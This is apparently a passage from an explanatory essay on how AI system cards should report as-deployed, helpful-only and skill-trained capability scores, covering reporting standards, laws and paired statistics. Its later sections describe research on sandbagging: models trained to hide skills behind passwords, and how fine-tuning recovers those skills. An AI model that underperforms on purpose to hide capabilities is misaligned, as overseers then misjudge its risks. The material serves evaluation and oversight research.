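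These gains of more than 60 points can't come from layout alone, because the boxes contained data on effectiveness that the advertisements lacked. Brick and colleagues criticize earlier fact-box research for comparing messages with different content. Both designs are still useful for system cards, because the Dartmouth trials resemble the choice between publishing a second score and omitting it, while the British trial resembles the choice between a table and a paragraph once both scores are public. If the results carry over, publishing the second score matters far more than its format.

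Whether better understanding leads to better decisions is less certain. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recommends showing benefits and harms side by side and states that fact boxes improve decision making. Steven Woloshin, a co-author, helped develop the drug facts box. Brick and colleagues found no change in decisions, but neither treatment in their study was clearly the right choice, so better-informed readers had no obvious reason to choose differently.

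Food labels are a closer match because they can show the same quantity in two ways. *Improving the design of nutrition labels to promote healthier food choices* reviews research on labels with one column for a single serving and another for the whole package. When two products had the same kind of label, the format did not significantly affect how well people picked the healthier one. When the labels differed, people did best if one product had two columns and the other had a single column for a package of two servings. With that pairing, 75% picked the healthier product and 68% got the calories per package right.

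The same review describes a study in which 687 Canadians looked at a bottle of Coca-Cola. Overall, 35.8% underestimated the calories in the whole bottle, and people who saw a figure for the whole bottle were more likely to get it right than people who saw one per serving. The per-serving figure was correct, but it described a smaller amount than the one people were asked about. A policymaker who uses an as-deployed score to judge what a thief could do with the weights makes a similar mistake.

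These cases differ from system cards in two ways. A shopper can multiply the calories per serving by the number of servings, but a system card reader can't convert an as-deployed score into an adapted one by simple multiplication. Patients and shoppers also decide for themselves or their families, whereas an official has to consider ordinary users, people who use jailbreaks and people who can retrain a model. None of these studies tested whether readers could match each column to the right group of people.

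## What reporting standards and laws require

Readers need to know which configuration produced a score to match it to the right group of people. The most detailed standard for disclosing this is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It is voluntary and covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. European and US laws require safety reports from some developers but specify the contents in much less detail.

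### STREAM's minimum and full credit

STREAM has 28 criteria. For each one, a report earns a full point if it gives all the details, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. Four criteria bear directly on pairs of scores:

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which tested variants were identical to the released model, and which had its full safeguards | If the testers didn't test the released model, an estimate of how its ability differs; consistent labels for the variants |
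| Safeguards | A list of them; whether testers tried to get around them or used a variant without them | Which ones were active for each variant; effort spent on getting around them; how far refusals affected the test |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling, tools and scaffold; whether the testers fine-tuned the model | Limits on time or tokens; sampling settings; data or methods used for fine-tuning |
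| Other test conditions | Whether testers tried major variations, and what happened | Whether the report gives the highest score from any condition; whether testers looked for contamination |

The safeguards criterion comes closest to requiring side-by-side scores. If a developer tests misuse only with a variant whose safeguards have been removed, it must show that variant's results beside those of the model with safeguards. But this rule appears only in the detailed checklist at the end of the paper. The main text requires the developer only to disclose that it used such a variant. McCaslin and colleagues think developers should ideally test models both with and without safeguards, but the standard doesn't require it.

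A developer can get full credit for the model version without testing the released model, since a short description of the difference in ability is enough. In the invented example at the start, the developer could publish the helpful-only score of 48%, say that the released model has similar knowledge, and omit its score of 20%. Readers would be alerted to the difference if they saw the number of refused questions, but a report can reach the minimum without giving that number.

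None of the elicitation criteria requires developers to report the computing power spent on fine-tuning. The "resource ceilings" in STREAM are limits on the model's time or tokens while it answers. Two developers could train on the same data with the same method, one for an hour and the other for a month, and earn the same credit. A sample answer describes six researchers working on elicitation for eight weeks, but the elicitation criterion doesn't require developers to report staff time.

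McCaslin and colleagues also wrote a sample answer for reporting other test conditions. Their hypothetical model scores 47.3% with the standard setup, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with more scaffolding, higher limits and the best of five answers. The last step changes both the limits and the sampling, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the final 11.1-point gain. All three scores are for the final model, so the example doesn't show how to present a helpful-only variant beside it.

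Because scores go out of date, another criterion requires developers to state how better elicitation might improve the model over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if they release the weights. In the sample answer, users raise performance on most tasks by a factor of about 1.3 within three or four months. The same factor would raise the helpful-only score in the invented example from 48% to about 62%, well above the 50% danger line.

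Only information in the model report itself counts toward compliance. This helps readers, who otherwise have to combine several documents, as they do for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues described the training data in their research paper, so OpenAI would get credit for that description only if the model card repeated it.

In early 2026 NIST sought comments on AI 800-2, a draft set of preliminary best practices for automated benchmark tests of language models in general. It is aimed mainly at the technical staff who run such tests.

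### The audit of three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) later compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting separately, and all three then settled disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

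The audit counts 23 criteria instead of 28, presumably because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. For 16 of the 23, at least one report reached the minimum for at least one test. No single test came close to that total:

| Report | Best-documented test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | A set of laboratory-biology tests | 11 of 23 |
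| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A chemistry and biology knowledge test, or a virology test | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of them: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's ability.

The phrase "full details" understates the elicitation finding. If 16 of 23 criteria were met at least partly and elicitation is among the other seven, then no report met even the minimum for it. The reports did include some basic information, such as whether a model had web access, but the audit required every part of the minimum for half a point.

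One of their case studies shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the easier format had probably hidden the improvement.

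All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the audit isn't a fair measure of compliance. Reed and colleagues also chose companies whose reports were among the most detailed, so other companies' reports were probably worse. The audit is also out of date, because OpenAI published gpt-oss scores for each stage of adaptation a few months after the o3 card, and Anthropic now names a default snapshot. Reed and colleagues recommend repeating the audit on newer models.

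Some of the gaps would take little work to close, because a developer can copy the number of questions or the human experts' scores from the paper that introduced a test. Google left out the human scores for its virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave them for theirs. Of the three, only Google printed confidence intervals.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding. Companies can show that they comply with its rules on general-purpose models by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission can start enforcing these rules, for example by requesting information or recalling a model.

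The part about dangerous capabilities is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models. Its drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to be covered. A company that signs up has to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include:

- how the versions on the market or in use differ in their safeguards and risks;
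- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with how the testers elicited and scored them;
- how the scores compare across model versions and test settings;
- the access and other resources that the company gave its testers;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and "with the model fully elicited".

The last item resembles a pair of as-deployed and adapted scores, but it compares risks, which a developer could describe in words rather than numbers. The comparison of scores across versions largely makes up for this, because a company that has tested both a helpful-only model and the released one must show the AI Office how their scores differ.

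What counts as "fully elicited" also depends on the risk scenario, because testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in it. A helpful-only model may be enough if a company plans for an attacker with a jailbreak, but if it plans for someone who can retrain the weights, the testers have to retrain them too. Two Model Reports could therefore compare safeguarded models with quite different kinds of adapted model and both follow the Code.

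The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) used a plainer comparison, of risk with and without mitigations, but included a warning that material in the draft might not reach the final version. The idea survived in new wording that requires more than switching off safeguards, because elicitation also includes tools, prompting and fine-tuning. However, the new wording doesn't explicitly require the safeguards to be off.

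Companies must give their testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". This clause doesn't require a company without such a version to build one, but the company may still have to if its testers can't otherwise match the attackers.

The Code comes closer than STREAM to requiring disclosure of the adaptation budget. It lists computing power, staff, engineering support and time among the resources testers need, and says at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks. The Model Report has to describe what the testers received, so the AI Office should learn roughly what resources they had, but it may not learn how much of those went into fine-tuning.

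The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These could reveal refusals that the scores don't show. Five samples would include at least one refusal 99% of the time if the model refused 60% of the questions, but only 41% of the time if it refused 10%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which would help when refusals are rare.

Companies must also update a Model Report when they have good reason to think that the case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened, for instance by further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update every six months, with a list of changes.

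The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. Companies publish only a summary, and only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office could therefore receive a comparison between variants that readers of the system card do not see.

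Outsiders have to judge compliance from what companies choose to publish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' public reports with the Code's rules on elicitation and recorded practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests. With this method, a company that trained its models thoroughly but didn't report it would look the same as one that did no such training.

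### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in a system card.

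The law doesn't require developers to name the configuration they tested. They could summarize results from the protected model, a helpful-only variant or a mixture without saying which. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban might cover a developer who presented a score lowered by refusals as proof that the model lacked an ability, but courts would have to decide that, and it would be simpler to label the tested configuration clearly.

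Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This requirement is relevant to helpful-only models, which are available to some employees but never to customers.

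The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The records would therefore have had to include the model variant, safeguards and scaffold, though developers would not have had to publish these details. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and the record-keeping requirement appears to have been dropped.

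### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A detailed account of how a developer made a model more dangerous could help someone else do the same. It could also attract attackers by showing that the work requires few resources. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because attackers can try the method on the released weights immediately.

The danger depends on which details are published. A label such as "cyber classifiers off" or a count of refused questions doesn't help an attacker. A list of the documents that made a model better at designing pathogens would be much more useful to one. The objection is therefore a good reason to withhold some training data, but not to omit the name of the variant.

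The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts such information by who should see it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has one tier for the public, one for trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, and a private one for those who have to protect the model. Its tiers don't always agree with the other rules:

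| Detail of an adapted score | Forum's tier | STREAM | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model the testers used | Public, with exceptions for vulnerable models | Minimum | AI Office |
| Scaffolding and fine-tuning | Trusted networks; general principles may be public | Minimum, with more for full credit | AI Office |
| Specific training data | Private | A description of data or methods, for full credit | Not listed separately |
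| Staff hours spent on elicitation | May be public | Not required | AI Office, within testers' resources |
| Computing power for fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not required | AI Office, possibly within testers' resources |

The Forum and STREAM differ most on fine-tuning. The Forum's members and experts did not agree on making the details public, although many of the experts wanted to. They did accept that a developer might publish the number of hours spent improving a model, which would give readers more information about the adaptation budget than most system cards do. A developer could probably publish the total computing power used as well, since it reveals the scale of the effort without explaining the method.

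The Frontier Model Forum also allows the tier to depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful details private. This is sensible for each model separately, but if developers did it consistently, they would publish the most about their least dangerous models, and readers might learn to treat a sudden lack of detail as a warning.

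If details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM instead lets the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The developer then loses no credit for leaving them out. The independent body could confirm, for example, that the testers trained the model on suitable data and for long enough, without naming the data.

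Such a statement is only as good as the reviewer's access and independence, and both were limited in METR's review of the gpt-oss tests.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, has tried to address this problem in a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published the practices it follows. It asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the released product and another without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. In its reports, SecureBio states which configurations it received and whether its access was too limited to judge the model properly.

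A developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information before publication, but can't have a result removed for being unfavorable. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. This helps readers who can't see the missing text, and developers could easily add the same statement to their own system cards.

These practices still depend on developers' cooperation. SecureBio can request a version of a model without safeguards, but the developer can refuse. SecureBio's published list of what it discloses covers scaffolds, tools and settings, but doesn't mention the computing power or data used to train a model further.

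## A worked disclosure of budget, data and procedure

None of these standards requires developers to publish everything a reader needs to interpret a gap between two scores. The table below lists that information for the invented model introduced at the start, which answered 200 questions and had a danger line of 50%. The table is a proposal based on the published evidence. No standard or law requires it, nobody has tested it on readers, and all its figures are invented.

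| Entry | As deployed | Helpful-only | Skill-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 200 | 40 (20%) | 96 (48%) | 112 (56%) |
| 95% margin of error | ±5.5 points | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Refusals | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint | Release version | Release version, trained to comply | Helpful-only variant, trained on the skill |
| Safeguards outside the weights | On | Off | Off |
| Jailbreaks tried | None | Not needed | Not needed |
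| Added training data | None | 2,000 unsafe requests | 3,000 practice problems from the same field |
| Overlap with the test | No added data | No matches | Six near-copies, removed before training |
| Computing power, published run | None | 500 H100-hours | 20,000 H100-hours |
| Computing power, all runs | None | 1,500 H100-hours | 105,000 H100-hours |
| Staff time | 1 person-week | 2 person-weeks | 12 person-weeks |
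| Training runs tried | None | 3 | 9: three at each of three budgets |
| How testers picked the run | No choice to make | Fewest refusals on 100 other requests | Best score on 100 other questions |
| Scores at smaller budgets | None | None | 53% at 5,000 hours, 55% at 10,000 |
| Scaffold | No tools | No tools | No tools |
| Sampling | One answer per question | One answer per question | One answer per question |

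### What each entry prevents

Reporting the 120 refusals makes readers less likely to mistake the 20% score for a measure of the model's knowledge. The checkpoint and safeguards entries show that customers can get only the first of the three scores.

The entry on jailbreaks shows that the testers asked only plain questions, so the 28-point gap between the first two columns doesn't measure how well the safeguards stand up to attack.

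The data, computing power, staff time and number of runs are all reasons not to treat 48% or 56% as the highest score anyone could get. Staff time can matter as much as computing power. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained some models to hide skills and another team tried to identify those models. In the round that allowed training, the second team had 80 person-hours. It ran out of time before it could train the models on hacking tasks, and it cleared a model that was hiding its hacking skill. Later analysis showed that training on a single worked example would have raised that model's hacking score by about 35 points. If a report left out the staff hours, a reader could mistake the low score for a limit of the model.

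Skill training needs data that resembles the test without containing it. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) also distinguishes related tasks from leaked test questions, and describes checking about 6 million training examples for leaks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) goes beyond identical wording, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

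Even a small overlap can noticeably raise a score. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* reports that the developers of the Tulu 3 models exclude a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their tests. On a 200-question test, that rule would allow up to four leaked questions from each dataset. If the model would otherwise have missed all four, the leak would add 2 points to its score, a quarter of the gain from skill training. The testers in the example therefore removed every match they found.

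How testers choose a run also affects the score. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of research practice, recommends separating tuning from testing. Taylor and colleagues' second team instead kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test itself, which probably inflated its reported gains somewhat. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, to decide when to stop training, and reported results on different challenges.

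The scaffold and sampling are the same in all three columns, so they can't explain the gaps. If they differed, readers would have the same problem as with OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra.

### How certain the 8-point gain is

A score has a margin of error partly because the 200 questions are a sample of those that the testers could have asked. If the helpful-only and skill-trained variants had answered two unrelated sets of 200 questions, the 95% margin on the difference between them would be:

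1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 200) = 9.8 points

The gain of 8 points is smaller than that, so the training might have added nothing. But the two variants answered the same questions, and a paired comparison uses this. Suppose both got 82 questions right and both missed 74. Of the other 44, the model solved 30 only after the training and 14 only before it. Only these 44 contribute to the difference, and the margin becomes:

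1.96 × √(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)² / 200) / 200 = 6.4 points

The gain is now between about 1.6 and 14.4 points. The training very probably helped, though the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

Readers need the 30 and the 14 to do this calculation, because the two percentages aren't enough. A developer can publish both numbers without revealing any of the questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that technical reports include the difference between each pair of models, its paired standard error and the correlation between their scores. The testers also need to allow for any groups of related questions, such as five about the same laboratory protocol, because answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together.

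The same counts can be used in a McNemar test, which gives the probability, here about 2%, that chance alone would split the 44 questions at least as unevenly as 30 to 14. Taylor and colleagues used this test on 100 questions to check that their models that hid a skill really did better when it was unlocked.

Pairing doesn't help when comparing a score with the danger line, because the line is a fixed number and has no answers to pair. The 56% score has a range of roughly 49% to 63%, and the 48% score 41% to 55%. On this evidence, the developer can't claim that the helpful-only variant is below 50%. A cautious policy would treat a model as over the line whenever the upper end of its range is over it.

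None of these margins covers variation between training runs, so the developer should publish the test scores of all nine of its runs. If the three largest runs scored 56%, 55% and 54%, the result is fairly stable. If they scored 56%, 49% and 47%, an attacker with money for only one run might get nothing from it, while one who could afford several might do better than 56%.

### Giving the older model the same training

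Suppose that last year's model never refuses these questions and scores 45% with its released weights unchanged. The new model's 56% then looks like an advance of 11 points. The developer next gives the older model the same skill training, with the same 3,000 problems, computing power, number of runs (three) and rule for choosing among them. The older model's score rises to 53%, which reduces the gap to 3 points. If the two models disagree on about 44 questions, as in the previous example, the paired margin is 6.5 points, so the new model may not be better.

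The new model's measured score is still above the danger threshold. But the older model's score is now above it too, so the developer has to either explain why it set the threshold there or reconsider the safeguards on the older model, which it already sells.

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academics, calls it unfair to compare a tuned model with one left on its default settings. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied models whose developers had used knowledge of the test tasks during training. They don't regard this as cheating, but it distorts comparisons with models that had less of this training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, newer models seemed to make better use of their computing power than older ones. After they adjusted for training on the test tasks, old and new models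 followed the same trend.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, giving every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it. Zhang and colleagues still consider direct testing useful for judging how a model performs as released, which is a good reason to keep both columns.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. In published results, several fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter math model beat the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel gave every version, including the original, the same training. They used one question with its answer to teach the format, then had each model answer the test questions repeatedly and rewarded it for agreeing with its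 own most common answer. After this training, the average gap nearly vanished.

Some of the 27 points may have come from differences in how the original papers ran their tests. Real differences can also remain after equal training, since a version that had learned from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, consistently scored higher. The method uses the test questions, though not their answers, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of one test and scored them on the other half. The two scores were almost the same.

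Identical training can still favor one model. When Wang and Heckel trained a small math model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, its score on one test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, twice the gain in the invented example. Data chosen to suit the new model may suit its predecessor less well, and the 3-point advance could come from that choice. The developer could repeat the comparison with a second dataset, or put equal effort into finding good settings for each model and report that it did.

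### What scores at several budgets add

The developer trained the model with three amounts of computing power. The table below shows the results next to a second set that starts and ends at the same scores. Costs are based on $2 per hour for each H100 chip.

| H100-hours per run | Cost per run | Actual scores | Alternative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 48% | 48% |
| 5,000 | $10,000 | 53% | 50% |
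| 10,000 | $20,000 | 55% | 53% |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 56% | 56% |

A report with only the first and last rows would not distinguish the two cases. The actual scores rise quickly and then level off. Doubling the computing power again would probably add a point at most, so 56% is close to the limit of this method and dataset. The alternative scores gain 3 points with each of the last two doublings, and another doubling might well bring the model to 59%, so 56% mainly reflects how much computing power the developer used.

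However, the actual scores are more worrying for anyone concerned about attackers with little money. They pass the danger line with the first $10,000 of training, while the alternative scores only reach it at that price and pass it at $20,000.

A test with 200 questions is too small to tell the two cases apart reliably, because the scores never differ by more than 3 points. If a similar share of the answers changed between runs, the developer would need more than 900 questions to bring the paired margin down to 3 points. Averaging over several answers per question would also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, at about 4 points, which averaging reduces to 1 or 2 points.

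Curves of this kind are rare in safety reports, but Wallace and colleagues plotted gpt-oss's biology scores against the number of training steps, which shows when the improvement came. They didn't convert the steps into computing power or dollars, so the plot can't show what the same improvement would cost an attacker.

### Whether training revealed a skill or taught it

A gain from training may come from a skill the model already had but didn't show, or from one it has just learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that this matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden skill with little data and computing power, while teaching a new one requires more information.

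Neither the final score nor the training method is enough to tell whether training created a capability or drew out one the model already had. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out, training on good enough demonstrations can give a model behavior it would never have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning sometimes only strengthens what the model could already do.

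In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in models with about 7 billion parameters by fine-tuning them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden skills through further training, without using the password. Because they could measure the full skills by entering the password, they knew how much there was to recover.

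For tasks with long answers, such as programming and math, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred. Poor demonstrations left the models below their full ability, no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations often worked too, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer to reward.

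These locks may have been unusually easy to remove, because the researchers had added them to finished models. In a toy experiment, tiny models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their method only covers skills that some prompt could bring out, so it doesn't show how much harm people could do by teaching a model something new.

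In 2025 Taylor and colleagues used larger models, including two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that hid skills. Training on one correct demonstration of a test task fully restored the hidden performance of both. But models that hid nothing sometimes improved too, by up to 10 points on science and reasoning tests. The 8-point gain in the invented example is within that range, so it isn't evidence that the model had hidden anything.

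One of the hiding models gained about 36 points on the hacking test, although the password raised its score by only 13. Most of that gain must have come from something other than undoing the lock. The tic-tac-toe training was close to training on the test itself, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win every game by copying the one it had seen.

The second team also tried training the models only to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden skills didn't come back and most test scores got worse. Earlier studies had more success with this method, using training data closer to the tests. A helpful-only score such as the invented 48% may therefore understate the model's ability, even when the model refuses nothing.

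These experiments suggest three checks for the developer in the example, none of them conclusive:

- Test tasks that the training left out. One hiding model gained 17 points in hacking after training on a single science answer, which suggests that the training had lifted a general restraint. The other hid only its hacking skill and showed no such spillover. A model with nothing to hide also gained 10 points on reasoning questions from one programming example.
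- Train on very little data. If one worked example lifts the score from 48% to 54%, the model probably had most of the ability already. If it needs all 3,000 problems, it more likely learned something new, though poor demonstrations or a deeper lock can also slow recovery.
- Give the same training to a weaker model that is known to lack the skill. If that model gains just as much, the training probably taught both models something simple, such as how to format their answers.

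The older model can serve as a rough control. It gained 8 points from the full training, the same as the new model, so nothing suggests that the new model had more hidden ability than the older one. The comparison would be stronger if the developer knew that the older model had no hidden ability.

Donoway and colleagues offer a way to put a number on the difference. Before the model trains on each example, the testers record its loss, which measures in bits how poorly it predicted the correct answer. They then calculate:

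excess description length = sum of the recorded losses − number of examples × final loss on new examples

Suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits, and both end at 0.5 bits. The first reaches 0.5 bits after one example, so its recorded losses add up to 2 + 99 × 0.5, or 51.5 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 1.25 bits, so its losses add up to 125 bits, and the same subtraction leaves 75. The second model took in 50 times as much information from the data, so training probably taught it a skill that the first model already had.

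The measure depends on the training method, so testers can compare only models trained the same way. Learning the answer format can also produce a rapid early improvement that looks like a revealed skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer, without the words around it. If the early rise from 48% to 53% in the example disappeared under this rule, learning the format would be the likely cause.

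The companion experiments in *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) support the basic idea. In many cases, when a model already had the skill, a few bits of information from one example unlocked a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports an even smaller intervention. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions that such models can have, recovered up to half of the performance gap between a model before and after fine-tuning.

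Researchers are also building locks that are harder to remove. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses one ordinary password-locked model and another with extra training that changes its internal workings as well as its answers. To find the parts of the network responsible for the poor performance, the researchers compare the locked model's normal behavior with its behavior when they write the beginning of its answer. This method recovers some of the hidden skill without further training. The gain therefore can't come from teaching the model, so it would be useful evidence in a system card.

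### Objections to publishing this much

Cost is the most practical objection. The nine skill-training runs and the three helpful-only runs used 106,500 H100-hours, and three matching runs for the older model would take another 60,000. At $2 an hour, all fifteen runs would cost about $333,000, excluding salaries. They would use about 8% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

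Most of the entries take almost no work to report because the testers already know which checkpoint they used, how many questions it refused and how many runs they tried. The main expenses are repeating the runs and retraining the older model. A developer could start with one cheap run and continue only if the score came near the threshold for dangerous capability. It needs to retrain the older model only if it wants to say how much has changed.

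A second objection is that so many figures give readers a false sense of precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the invented example, the true paired margin would be between 11 and 16 points instead of 6.4, and the 8-point gain would no longer be clearly above zero.

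That is a good reason to round scores to whole points and to state which sources of error a margin covers. It isn't a reason to publish less, because a bare "56%" looks more exact than "56%, with a range of 49% to 63%, from the best of three runs". Staff time will be approximate, but readers can tell from even a rough figure whether two people worked for a week or 20 worked for a year.

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can choose the budget that gives the score it wants. With the alternative scores above, a company could stop before 5,000 hours to stay under the danger line, or train for much longer to advertise its model's skill. In either case it could report its budget truthfully, and the table would not correct for the choice.

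A developer is less likely to understate a model's adapted capability if it sets the training budget before the first test and bases it on what the attacker it is worried about could spend. If that attacker could spend $40,000 on training, a score from $8,000 of training doesn't measure what the attacker could achieve, and a reader can see the mismatch from the table. Reporting scores at several budgets also helps, because readers can see whether the score was still rising when the developer stopped.

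A dishonest developer could still leave out unfavorable runs. Readers can't detect a missing run from a system card, but an outside evaluator with access to the training logs could count the runs and confirm when the developer fixed the budget.
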